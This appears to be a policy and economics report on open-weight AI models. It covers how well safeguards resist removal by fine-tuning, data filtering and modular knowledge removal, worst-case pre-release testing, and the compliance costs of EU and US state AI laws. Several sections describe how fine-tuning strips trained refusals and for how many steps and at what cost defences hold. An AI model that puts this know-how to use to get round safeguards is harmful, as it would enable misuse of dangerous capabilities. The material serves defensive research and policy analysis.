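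Researchers often report that their defences withstand training on thousands of examples or more. When other researchers attack these defences, the best hold for only several hundred training steps, according to Casper and colleagues. One likely reason is that developers train against a narrow range of attacks, and an attacker can use others. A defence against fine-tuning may also fail when someone compresses the model or merges it with another. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists eight kinds of modification that a developer should consider and finds that current safeguards typically fail across them.

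Safeguards that survive several rounds of fine-tuning tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency, which makes the model harder to sell. Casper and colleagues also point out that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model, so the realistic aim is to make removing them too much trouble for most attackers. A safeguard that withstands several hundred steps of fine-tuning doesn't add much trouble, because someone with the hardware and skill to run 100 steps can usually run 1,000.

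### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

*Deep Ignorance* takes a different approach, keeping the model from learning dangerous material at all. O'Brien and colleagues filtered the pretraining data to remove biology that could help someone make a weapon. They used harmless but related knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous information.

1. Search each document for terms taken from a collection of about 24,000 papers on sensitive biology.
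2. Accept documents with fewer than two of these terms, which made up about 92% of the pretraining data.
3. Send the others to a small classifier that tells sensitive biology from ordinary science, and discard those it flags.

A stricter version of the filter skipped the classifier and discarded every document the keyword search flagged. O'Brien and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on the filtered data and compared them with one trained on the unfiltered data.

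The filtered models knew far less about the sensitive topics, and they did no better than chance on questions that didn't list possible answers. On tests of general knowledge and common sense, they did about as well as the unfiltered model. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. The filtered models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 steps, more than ten times the number earlier defences had withstood.

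Fine-tuning has to teach a model any subject that was filtered out of its training data, but it only has to bring back knowledge that a model was trained to withhold. This is why *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) describes careful selection of training data as currently the hardest safeguard to remove after release.

But training for 10,000 steps is inexpensive. Each attack took about 17 hours on two chips, or 34 chip-hours, which would cost roughly $100 at $3 per chip-hour. The training text may be harder to obtain. O'Brien and colleagues note that the research dataset behind their tests and its accompanying questions cost over $200,000 to make, and that truly dangerous material would probably require more expertise. Filtering also produces a collection of the documents an attacker would want, so the team did not publish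 what it had removed. If someone shared such a dataset, later attackers would pay only for the computing.

### When the prompt supplies what the model lacks

A model can use information it never learned if someone puts it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions and gave the models a scientific abstract containing the answer to each. The filtered models answered well. Adding circuit breaking made them worse at using the abstracts, but no defence withstood fine-tuning combined with an abstract in the prompt.

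This matters because many AI systems can search the web. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person could find the same dangerous instructions with the same search tool, so the model would add little. However, experts know better than beginners what to search for and which results to trust. Casper and colleagues think it is plausible that this is also true of models, in which case a filtered model would be less useful to an attacker than an unfiltered one, even with a search engine. They knew of no direct test of this in large models.

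Filtering also works better against some dangers than others. It can remove specialised facts that appear in few documents, but it has not reliably prevented toxic language, which takes little specialised knowledge. Cyberattacks are a difficult case because attackers and defenders use the same knowledge of software flaws. If Moonshot had filtered out everything that helped K3 write exploits, K3 might also have become worse at finding and fixing bugs, which customers pay for.

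The results also come from small models that were not trained as chat assistants. K3 has about 400 times as many parameters, and a more capable model might infer some of the missing knowledge from harmless sources. OpenAI filtered hazardous biology out of the pretraining data for its gpt-oss models, but Casper and colleagues report that this filtering was ineffective, which suggests that success depends heavily on how a developer filters the data.

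### Knowledge in removable modules

Filtering leaves every user without the removed knowledge, including vaccine researchers who need it. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026), by researchers from the company AE Studio, Anthropic and elsewhere, describes a way to store such knowledge separately. The method, called GRAM, adds a small module to each layer of the model for each sensitive subject. Training on virology data always updates the virology module, but only some of that data also updates the model's shared parameters. A developer can then delete the module before releasing the weights.

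Roland and colleagues measured what remained with a compute ratio:

compute ratio = training an ordinary model needs to match this one ÷ the ordinary model's full training

A ratio of 0.6 for virology means the model predicts virology text as well as an ordinary model did 60% of the way through its training. The ratio doesn't fall to zero when the module is removed, because much of predicting a virology paper depends on general English and science.

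In a model with 800 million parameters, deleting modules with GRAM worked about as well as filtering the data, with little loss of performance on other subjects. GRAM worked better than filtering when half the training data had no subject labels. The compute ratio for the removed subjects was 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with filtering, because the filter let unlabelled virology papers through and the whole model learned from them. GRAM also worked in models of other sizes, up to five billion parameters.

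The attack on the modules was much weaker than the one on the models in *Deep Ignorance*, using about half a million tokens, roughly one six-hundredth as many. Roland and colleagues say an attacker with much more data or computing power should expect to recover part of the knowledge. They did not test what happens when a developer later trains the model to follow instructions. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* calls the results preliminary and says the company has not used GRAM in any production model and may never do so.

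GRAM could make open release more commercially attractive. A developer could train one model with a separate module for each of four sensitive subjects, publish the weights without those modules, and sell approved laboratories access to the complete model through its own servers. Offering a general model and four specialised ones by filtering alone would take five training runs. If each run cost $100 million, GRAM would save about $400 million.

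Anthropic has an interest in this debate because it sells closed models. In a July 2026 statement, it argued that guardrails are very difficult to apply to open weights, but it named modular training as a possible way to make open-weight models safer.

### Testing the worst case before release

A developer can also measure how dangerous a model becomes once its safeguards are gone, and release it only if the risk is acceptable. OpenAI did this before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) simulated a well-resourced attacker by fine-tuning the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it on exercises in breaking into deliberately vulnerable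 systems.

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the modified model did not reach OpenAI's "High" capability level in either field. OpenAI also found that on most biology tests, at least one other open-weight model already scored about as well as gpt-oss. An attacker would then gain little from the release, although small increases in risk can add up over successive releases. The independent evaluator METR (2025) reviewed the testing method but not whether OpenAI should release the weights.

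This approach doesn't require tamper resistance, but it works only for models that remain below the danger level. If OpenAI's attack team had pushed gpt-oss above "High", the company would have had to withhold the weights, remove the knowledge or accept the risk. A closed developer with an equally capable model could release it behind classifiers, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. Without better tamper resistance, a developer that takes these risks seriously may therefore be able to sell access to its most capable models but not publish their weights.

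The tests also favour companies with expertise. OpenAI credited its "field-leading training stack" with making the simulated attack strong. A smaller developer might get a reassuring result only because its attack was weak. As of early 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported such tests before release.

### Who can afford tamper resistance

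Data filtering is cheap for a company that is already pretraining a model. The classifier in *Deep Ignorance* used 0.83% as much computation as training. The filtering run took a day and a half on 80 chips, which would cost about $8,600 at $3 per chip-hour. The classifier's computation depends on the amount of text rather than the size of the model, so it would use about 0.08% as much computation as training a model ten times as large on the same text.

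That gives large models a slight advantage, but the important divide is between companies that pretrain models and companies that don't. Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek can filter their pretraining data whether or not they publish the weights. A start-up that adapts someone else's model can't, because the model has already learned whatever was in the original data. According to Fortune (2025), Stella Biderman, who had the original idea for *Deep Ignorance*, said that most academic and nonprofit groups are kept out of this kind of research by its expense.

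But a start-up can benefit from filtering that others have paid for. If Moonshot filtered the data for its next model, every company that downloaded the weights would get the protection at no extra cost. O'Brien and colleagues also published their filtering code and models, so another developer could build on their work. The start-up would still depend on the original developer's choice of what to remove, which might include a subject its customers need.

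Losing the filtered knowledge may cost an open-weight developer more than the filtering itself. If a developer with $200 million in revenue earned 5% of it from biotechnology firms, and half of them left because the model no longer knew enough virology, it would lose $5 million a year, several hundred times the $8,600 for the filtering run. A closed competitor could keep the knowledge and use classifiers and identity checks to decide who gets it. Open-weight developers of any size face this disadvantage, and modular training would reduce it only for those that also run their own service.

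### Closed models that customers can fine-tune

Some closed developers let customers fine-tune models on the developers' servers. Gomes argues that removable safeguards are therefore not a weakness specific to open weights. The $0.20 experiment supports this because GPT-3.5 Turbo was a closed model. Bengio and colleagues also list OpenAI's GPT-5 among the models that customers could fine-tune this way.

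The argument holds for trained refusals, which are just as shallow in a closed model, but not for the other safeguards. A closed model's developer can inspect a customer's training data, test the fine-tuned model, screen its answers and close the customer's account. Attackers can disguise harmful training data, and reliably detecting it is still an unsolved problem. But even if the fine-tuned model stops refusing, it stays on the developer's servers, subject to whatever classifiers the developer runs.

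Suppose a closed model's refusals stop 90% of harmful requests and a separate classifier stops 95% of the rest. Together they let through 0.5%. If a customer fine-tunes the refusals away, only the classifier remains, and 5% get through, ten times as many. A user who downloads an open-weight model can remove the refusals and leave out the classifier, so every harmful request gets through. Fine-tuning access gives closed models part of the weakness of open weights, but a developer can withdraw that access if it proves too dangerous.

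A closed model would have the same weakness if someone stole its weights. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft as of December 2025, but they warn that current security may not stop the most capable attackers and that some of the necessary improvements would take years. Developers of closed models have to pay for this security as long as their models are worth stealing, while Moonshot no longer has to pay for it for K3.

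## When the cost of compliance keeps rivals out

A law that requires safeguards makes an optional expense mandatory. It may also protect the largest developers, depending on which firms it covers and how heavily the cost falls on firms of different sizes. The main US state laws on frontier models exempt firms with annual revenue of up to $500 million from their most expensive duties, which removes most of the burden on newcomers. The European Union's AI Act has no such revenue threshold.

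### How a fixed cost affects small and large firms

Much of the cost of compliance is fixed, such as writing a safety framework, hiring an auditor and setting up a way to report incidents. If this work costs F dollars a year and the firm's annual revenue is R, then:

burden = F ÷ R

The table uses an illustrative F of $5 million a year.

| Annual revenue | Burden if the law covers every firm | Burden if firms up to $500 million are exempt |
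|---|---|---|
| $68 billion ($17 billion a quarter) | 0.007% | 0.007% |
| Just above $500 million | 1% | 1% |
| $50 million | 10% | 0 |

Without an exemption, the smallest firm would spend about 1,400 times as large a share of its revenue on compliance as the biggest firm. If the smallest firm made a 10% profit before the law, compliance would use up all of that profit.

An exemption solves this problem but creates a jump in cost at the threshold. Suppose a firm keeps 20 cents of each extra dollar of revenue as profit. Once its revenue passes $500 million, it needs another $25 million to recover the $5 million, so its profit would be higher at $500 million in revenue than at $520 million. A slow-growing firm might put off a product launch to stay below the threshold. The jump would matter little to an AI company whose revenue goes from $400 million one year to $800 million the next.

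### Why an established firm might want regulation

George Stigler defined barriers to entry narrowly, but he argued in a 1971 article that industries generally obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. In his view, an established industry gains more from rules that keep newcomers out than from subsidies, because subsidies attract newcomers who want a share.

In 1983, Steven Salop and David Scheffman described a related strategy, which economists call raising rivals' costs. A firm can profit from a rule that increases its own costs if the rule increases its rivals' costs by more. Suppose rivals can serve a customer for $10 a month and a dominant firm can for $8. The dominant firm can charge just under $10 and make almost $2. A safety rule then adds $2 per customer to the rivals' costs and 50 cents to the dominant firm's. The dominant firm can now charge almost $12, and its profit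 per customer rises to about $3.50, as long as customers keep buying at the higher price.

The politics of the state laws only partly fit these theories. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill, which requires annual outside audits, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). But NetChoice and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include some of the largest technology companies, opposed it. New York had dropped a similar audit requirement after months of negotiations in which industry had strong influence. California's lawmakers dropped theirs and raised the revenue threshold to meet objections, according to a California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysis. If large companies generally saw audits as protection from competition, they would have fought to keep the audit requirements.

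The exemptions also weaken the motive, since a law cannot raise costs for firms it doesn't cover. It raises costs for other large developers, particularly any that have not yet written a safety framework. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had such frameworks, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes, so a duty to publish one adds little to their costs.

### What the EU requires

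The AI Act requires all providers of general-purpose models to document them, give information to companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models that pose "systemic risk" must also test for and reduce serious dangers, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft and attack. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

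The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the rules for new models took effect in August 2025 and that the European Commission could enforce them from August 2026. Developers can follow a voluntary code of practice or show in some other way that they comply.

Open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties, though their developers still need the copyright policy and the training-data summary. A developer loses the exemption by charging for the model, as Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, and models with systemic risk do not qualify. The exemption therefore helps a university that gives away a small model but not a company that publishes the weights of a frontier model.

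The Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The two amounts are equal at a turnover of €500 million, so the maximum is more than 3% of turnover for smaller firms. For a firm with a turnover of €50 million, it is 30%. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) gives the Act's top fine as €35 million or 7% of turnover, but that fine applies to banned uses of AI, such as social scoring.

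A company that modifies someone else's model can become a provider with duties of its own. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, this generally happens only if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If the original took 3 × 10²⁵ operations, a start-up could use up to 10²⁵ operations on fine-tuning without becoming a provider. A hospital that trains a downloaded model on its discharge letters would use a tiny fraction of that.

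### What three US states require

California, New York and Illinois have passed closely related laws. All three laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU threshold. Their heaviest duties apply only to "large frontier developers", which also have annual revenue above $500 million. The table compares these developers' duties.

| Law | In force from | Deadline for reporting serious incidents | Outside audit | Maximum civil penalty |
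|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | None | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | None | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Every year from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

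A large frontier developer must publish a framework that explains how it identifies and reduces catastrophic risks, secures unreleased weights and manages internal use of its models. Under the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, it must review the framework every year, publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new model and normally report to the state on internal use every three months. California also requires a way for employees to raise concerns anonymously, with monthly updates on the company's response, according to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025).

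A developer that trains a frontier model but earns less than $500 million has much lighter duties. It must publish basic facts about the model, such as its release date, languages and intended uses, and report critical safety incidents. New York's clause on civil penalties mentions only large developers.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* adds the audits. The auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer, must see unredacted documents and must report any significant departure from the law's requirements. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. A company that first qualifies as large after 2027 must start audits 90 days after it qualifies.

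However, the auditor checks whether the company follows its own framework, not whether the framework is good enough, so a newcomer can limit the cost by promising less. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights criticises existing frameworks for commitments too vague to audit, such as a statement that the company "may" seek outside advice.

New York also charges large developers for the cost of running its new AI safety office. California's law has no such charge, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The New York act requires developers to pay "pro rata" but doesn't give the formula. Suppose the office costs $10 million a year and covers ten developers. Equal shares would cost each of them $1 million, or 0.2% of revenue for a firm at $500 million and 0.0015% for one at $68 billion. If the state instead divided the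 bill in proportion to revenue, every firm would pay the same percentage.

Releasing a model openly does not exempt its developer from any of these duties, because New York and Illinois define deployment to include letting others copy or modify a model. But CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the New York and California laws apply only to developers, so a host that only runs someone else's model has no duties under either. New York's definition of a frontier developer counts only the computing power that a developer has used or intends to use itself, so a start-up that lightly fine-tunes a huge downloaded model would not become one.

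Some open-weight models with trillions of parameters may also fall below the states' computing threshold, and so not count as frontier models under state law. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per token for each parameter in use. Suppose a model like Kimi K3, which uses only a few of its experts at a time, has 100 billion parameters in use and trains on 40 trillion tokens. Its training would take 6 × 10¹¹ × 4 × 10¹³ = 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the EU threshold but only about a quarter of the states' threshold. The real figures may differ, and later training counts towards the total.

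### Estimates of the cost

The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) gives the most detailed cost estimate for general-purpose models. The think tank, which favours stricter rules, estimated the cost of complying with the demanding version of the AI Act that the European Parliament had proposed. It assumed that five extra staff would test each model for at least three months, that an outside evaluator would also test it, and that the developer would spend €360,000 on documentation and quality management.

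| Operations used in training | Total investment in the model | Compliance cost | Share of investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | €61 million | €0.82 million | 1.34% |
| 10²⁵ | €234 million | €0.98 million | 0.42% |
| 10²⁶ | €1,993 million | €1.41 million | 0.07% |

Computation rises a hundredfold from the first row to the last, while the cost of compliance rises by about 70%. Because compliance is nearly a fixed cost, its share is 19 times as high for the smallest model as for the largest. Even for the smallest model, however, the share is only 1.34%, which is unlikely to decide whether anyone builds it.

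The main weakness of the estimate is that it counts only the staff a developer would add to an existing red team. A newcomer would have to pay for the red team as well as the extra staff. The Future Society also compared the cost with investment rather than revenue, so the percentages do not measure F ÷ R.

Critics of the Act often cite a much higher figure. *Red Teaming AI Policy* repeats estimates of up to €400,000 per system and 17% of development costs. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) traces the 17% to a 2021 study by Laurer and colleagues. Lawmakers had not yet added the rules for general-purpose models at that point, so the 17% estimate concerns "high-risk" applications, such as software that screens job applicants. A start-up that builds such an application has to comply whether the underlying model is open or closed.

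In 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring quarterly reports on advanced AI models. It expected the reports to take a total of 5,000 hours a year across at most 15 companies, or about 333 hours each if all 15 had to report. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank generally sceptical of regulation, writes in *How much might AI legislation cost in the U.S.?* that three business groups called the figure far too low and one chief executive put the cost at $570,000 to $815,500 a year per company. Official estimates of paperwork are often unreliable, and can be too high as well as too low. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, reviewed 200 such estimates in 2018 and found one that was too low by as much as $270 million and another that was too high by more than 12 million hours.

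Rinehart (2025), in *Why New York’s New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, asked several AI models to read a draft of the RAISE Act and estimate how long compliance would take. They estimated 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and 280 to 1,600 in each later year. At $200 an hour, the first year would cost $214,000 to $562,000. This is weak evidence, since the AI models had no records of what compliance costs real companies, and the draft included audits that New York later removed. But it comes from a critic of the bill, and even the highest first-year cost is only 0.11% of revenue for a firm at the $500 million threshold.

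None of these estimates comes close to $5 million a year, because they mostly leave out the cost of the safeguards. Rinehart's highest figure would rise to about $4.4 million with the addition of $2.86 million for the quarterly red-teaming and five safeguards engineers from the earlier two-host example, and an invented $1 million for an audit. An F of $5 million is therefore too high for paperwork alone but reasonable for a company that also has to build a safety team.

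### Evidence from data protection law

The AI laws are too new for anyone to have measured their effect on competition. The closest evidence comes from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018 and applied to small firms as well as large ones.

Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They concluded that GDPR caused about a third of available apps to disappear and that the number of new apps fell by half after it took effect.

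Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, studied the companies that supply websites with advertising, analytics and similar tools. Shortly after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect, websites used 15% fewer of these vendors for EU visitors. They were more likely to drop small vendors than large ones. Google and Facebook gained market share, and a standard index of market concentration rose by 17%.

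Despite these effects, the average cost was small. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reviews studies that found the GDPR cut technology firms' profits by 2.1% and the data they stored by 26%, but raised production costs by only 0.1% to 0.6%. It concludes that small firms bore most of the burden and large firms benefited from the resulting concentration. This is the pattern to expect from F ÷ R, since a cost that is trivial on average can still ruin a firm with almost no revenue.

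The evidence from apps applies poorly to frontier AI. One person can make an app in a few weeks and may earn nothing from it, so a modest legal bill is enough reason to withdraw it. A company that trains a model with 10²⁶ operations has already raised hundreds of millions of dollars. The GDPR restricted the use of personal data, which many apps needed for advertising, whereas the state AI laws mainly require plans, disclosures and reports. The GDPR also had no general exemption like the $500 million threshold.

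The evidence on vendors is more relevant because it concerns customers' choices. A website owner worried about their own legal risk, so they switched from a small vendor to a large one. A bank might likewise prefer an AI developer with a published framework and an auditor's report, even if the law exempts a smaller rival from both. The exemption would save the rival money without winning it the contract.

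The advantage mostly faded within months, so it did not amount to entrenchment. Johnson and colleagues found that vendor use and concentration had returned to roughly their earlier levels by the end of 2018, except among the advertising vendors that regulators watched most closely.

### Economic models of openness

Economists have also built mathematical models of how developers would respond to rules on openness. In the one by Qiu and colleagues, a generalist develops an AI model and decides how open to make it, from 0 (not released) to 1 (fully open). A specialist then fine-tunes it for a particular use, and the two share the revenue. A regulator sets a threshold θ for how open a model must be to count as open-source, and developers whose models fall below it pay a regulatory cost p.

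A more open model is cheaper to fine-tune, so the specialist improves it more. But the generalist gives up licence fees and receives only a better reputation in return. It opens the model just enough to qualify for the exemption if the cost of staying closed is high enough:

p > θ(δ + α₀/α₁ − ε − c)α₁

Here δ is the generalist's share of revenue from a closed model, α₀ is the model's performance before fine-tuning, α₁ is its performance afterwards, ε is the value of a good reputation and c is the cost of running the model. Revenue equals α₁.

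For example, α₀ and α₁ are both 1 for a strong model that fine-tuning barely improves. If θ is 0.3, δ is 0.9, ε is 0.15 and c is 0.01, the formula gives 0.3 × 1.74 = 0.52, so the regulatory cost would have to exceed 52% of revenue before the generalist opened the model. Much of this threshold comes from the assumption that preparing an open release is expensive, and more so for models that perform better. Without that cost, the threshold would be 22%, still far more than the 1% that a firm just above $500 million would pay in the earlier example.

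The three possible results depend on how good the model is and how strict the rule is.

1. If the threshold is too demanding for the penalty, the generalist stays closed and pays. Both players lose, and nobody gets a more open model. When both the threshold and the penalty are very high, the generalist withdraws from the market.
2. If the model starts out weak, a moderate rule can benefit both players, because the specialist's improvements increase the revenue they share.
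3. If the model starts out strong, a rule that makes the generalist open it transfers income to the specialist. Qiu and colleagues compare this with Meta's release of Llama, which gave up licence fees but let others build improved versions cheaply.

Here, an exemption for open models subsidizes openness, which is the opposite of what the entrenchment argument predicts. But the model has only one generalist, so it cannot show whether regulation keeps out a second generalist. It also leaves out safety risks, and the AI Act's exemption does not cover the strongest models.

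*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyses a market over two periods, with a newcomer arriving in the second. In the first, an established developer sets its licence fee and level of openness, and a customer adapts the developer's model for its own product. In the second, a rival offers another model. The customer's experience makes it cheaper to stay with the first developer, while published tools and documentation make it cheaper to switch.

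The established developer's response depends on how much the customer learns. If the customer learns little, the developer is fully open, charges a high fee and accepts that the customer will leave. If the customer learns more, the developer keeps the fee high and restricts openness to retain the customer. If the customer learns a great deal, the developer lowers the fee and becomes more open again, because a customer that experienced will probably stay anyway.

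A law that requires full openness can backfire in the last of these cases. Under full openness, the customer will switch whatever the fee, so the developer stops offering a low one. Suppose the customer pays $70,000 to adapt the model and $20,000 in fees. Full openness cuts the adaptation cost to $50,000, but the developer raises its fees to $50,000, so the total goes from $90,000 to $100,000. The customer may then invest less in its product, and society can be worse off if this loss exceeds the later benefit of easier switching.

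The rival gains from the rule, however, so the rule does not entrench the established developer. The problem can also disappear if customers can apply what they have learned to another model. Xu, Wang and colleagues treat full openness as an extreme case, and current laws require far less. A customer can learn little from a safety framework about how to adapt a competing model.

A third model, from *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026), concerns firms that comply only on the surface. A vendor chooses how easy its system is to audit and how much to spend on preventing harm. It meets the visible standard and goes no further, because more transparency would cost money and expose it to penalties. Customers who find it hard to switch have little reason to monitor the vendor, so the vendor also does less to prevent harm.

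In the paper's numerical example, the probability of harm starts at 60%. The vendor's efforts reduce it to 37% when switching is hard and there are no independent audits, and to 27% when switching is easier. Strong independent audits combined with easier switching bring it to zero. These numbers illustrate the mechanism and are not estimates for real companies. If the mechanism is right, a rule that firms can satisfy with documents alone will keep few rivals out and do little for safety. Stronger audits would prevent more harm but cost a newcomer more.

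### Whether thresholds remove the burden or delay it

An exemption based on revenue only delays the burden until a firm grows, but it covers the years when the burden would be heaviest. The table follows a start-up whose revenue doubles every year, again with F at $5 million.

| Year | Revenue | Burden without an exemption | Burden with an exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 million | 50% | 0 |
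| 3 | $40 million | 12.5% | 0 |
| 5 | $160 million | 3.1% | 0 |
| 7 | $640 million | 0.8% | 0 |
| 8 | $1.28 billion | 0.4% | 0.4% |

The start-up stays exempt in year 7 because the state laws base the exemption on revenue in the previous calendar year. It saves $35 million over seven years, and when it has to comply, the cost is less than half a percent of its revenue.

The threshold does not help an open-weight developer that belongs to a large group, because the laws add together the revenue of all companies under common control. Alibaba, which earns most of its money from online shopping and cloud computing, would count as large even if its open models earned nothing, and it can afford the $5 million.

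Thresholds based on computing power, by contrast, cover more and more firms as computing gets cheaper, as Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. At $3 an hour for a chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, 10²⁶ operations cost about $208 million and 10²⁵ cost about $21 million. If the price of computing halved every two years, these amounts would fall to $26 million and $2.6 million after six years.

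In the three US states, the revenue threshold would still protect a small firm that crossed the computing threshold. In the EU, such a firm would be protected only if the Commission used its power to raise the computing threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather base regulation on a firm's spending, for example $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They argue that a high enough threshold would spare smaller companies and reduce the pressure towards concentration. Lawmakers can also lower a threshold. McGuireWoods (2025) notes that California's technology department must recommend updates to SB 53 every year.

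The computing threshold also limits how large compliance costs can be relative to computing costs in the US. At the prices above, a firm that reaches the threshold has spent around $208 million on computing for a single model, so a $5 million compliance bill adds about 2.4%. At the EU's lower threshold, the same bill would add 24%, though a bill of about €1 million, The Future Society's estimate, would add closer to 5%.

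The EU rules are therefore the most likely to deter a newcomer, particularly one that gives its weights away and has little revenue. If such a developer earned €20 million a year, complying would take 5% of its revenue at The Future Society's estimate of €1 million, or 25% if the cost were €5 million. A closed rival with the same model and €500 million in annual revenue would pay between 0.2% and 1%.

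## Safety rules that released weights cannot meet

A growing company can eventually afford to meet an expensive safety rule, but no amount of revenue would let Moonshot recall every copy of Kimi K3. If the law required developers to be able to withdraw their models, they could comply only by keeping the weights private. Such a rule would protect closed developers far more than a few million dollars in compliance costs would. In the United States in 2026, however, control over a model was also a liability, because the government could force a closed model off the market but could not recall copies of an open one.

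### Costly duties and impossible ones

The table shows which common duties a developer can still carry out after publishing a model's weights.

| Duty | Closed developer | Open-weight developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Can comply | Can comply at about the same cost |
| Test before release | Can test the system it will sell | Can comply, but should also test versions that others could make |
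| Report serious incidents | Can look for them in its own logs | Sees only its own service and relies on others for the rest |
| Monitor use | Can comply | Can comply only on its own service |
| Fix a weakness | Can fix it for every customer | Can publish a new version, but users can keep the old one |
| Label AI-generated content | Can label every output | Can build labels in, but users can remove them |
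| Withdraw the model | Can comply | Cannot comply |

Testing costs an open-weight developer more because the tests have to cover what other people could turn the model into. If a round of tests costs $300,000, for example, a closed developer that tests one system pays for one round, while an open-weight developer that also tests four fine-tuned versions pays $1.5 million. Alibaba could pay that, but a small firm might struggle to.

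Whether an open-weight developer can comply with a monitoring law depends on what the law covers. Moonshot could comply if it only had to monitor its own services, but not if it had to monitor its models wherever they run.

Lawmakers can also assign a duty to someone who can carry it out. Companies that host models could take over monitoring and repairs, and download sites could remove files, so open release could continue. That would protect ordinary customers but do much less to stop determined attackers.

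The state laws in California, New York and Illinois mostly require frameworks and reports, and Illinois also requires audits. Open-weight developers can provide all of these, so the laws make open release more expensive for large developers but not impossible.

### Lower danger limits for open models

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, published in November 2026, takes a general framework for frontier models, identifies the safety measures that depend on the developer's control after release, and proposes alternatives for open weights. Concordia AI, an independent AI safety organisation, wrote it with Z.ai, the Chinese developer of the open-weight GLM models.

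The general framework sorts models into green, yellow and red zones. A yellow model is acceptable only with extra safeguards, such as identity checks on users, filters on prompts and answers, and oversight of where people deploy it. All of these require the developer to control users' access to the model. Concordia AI and Z.ai therefore rely instead on earlier measures, such as filtered training data and worst-case tests, and on checks by other companies that host models or offer them for download.

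They also argue that an open model should count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one, because a closed developer can choose its users while an open release reaches everyone at once. Developers should therefore judge an open model by the most that a well-resourced attacker could get out of it.

Suppose a score of 70 on a test of hacking ability is too dangerous for public use, and fine-tuning can raise a model's score by 15 points. An open-weight developer should release only models that score up to 55. A closed developer that prevents such fine-tuning could release models that score up to 70, or higher if its classifiers block most attacks. The framework leaves the gap between these limits to judgement, and that judgement also depends on how well society can withstand an attack.

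A developer can eventually release the weights of a yellow model. Z.ai first gave GLM-5.3 to vetted security partners, then offered it more widely through its servers, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. During the early stages, the developer can still repair or withdraw the model. Staging therefore helps if testers find a problem before the weights are published, but it does not protect against problems discovered after people have downloaded them.

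The framework's requirements also depend on how a model compares with the best closed models. An open model that surpasses them needs the most testing and an outside audit, while one far behind them needs only simple checks. The start-up that adapts a small model for tax questions would therefore need only the simple checks.

Lower limits would still favour closed developers at the highest levels of capability, and the advantage could grow. If the limit for open models stayed at 55 while closed models improved from 70 to 90, the gap would widen from 15 points to 35. Better defences could allow the limit to rise, and Concordia AI and Z.ai note that open models can help build them.

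Z.ai, an open-weight developer, helped write rules that are stricter for open models than for closed ones, so the case for stricter treatment does not come only from companies that would profit from it. Z.ai may still gain an advantage over smaller open-weight developers that cannot afford the same tests.

### How Fable 5 lost its market for 18 days

In early June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to let the government test their most advanced models before release. Participation was voluntary, and a review would last up to 30 days. Lobbying had reportedly reduced this limit from 90 days, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

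On 12 June, the Commerce Department issued a separate order under its export-control powers that barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, a related model for approved users. The ban covered people in allied countries and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The company said officials had given it only verbal evidence of a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak".

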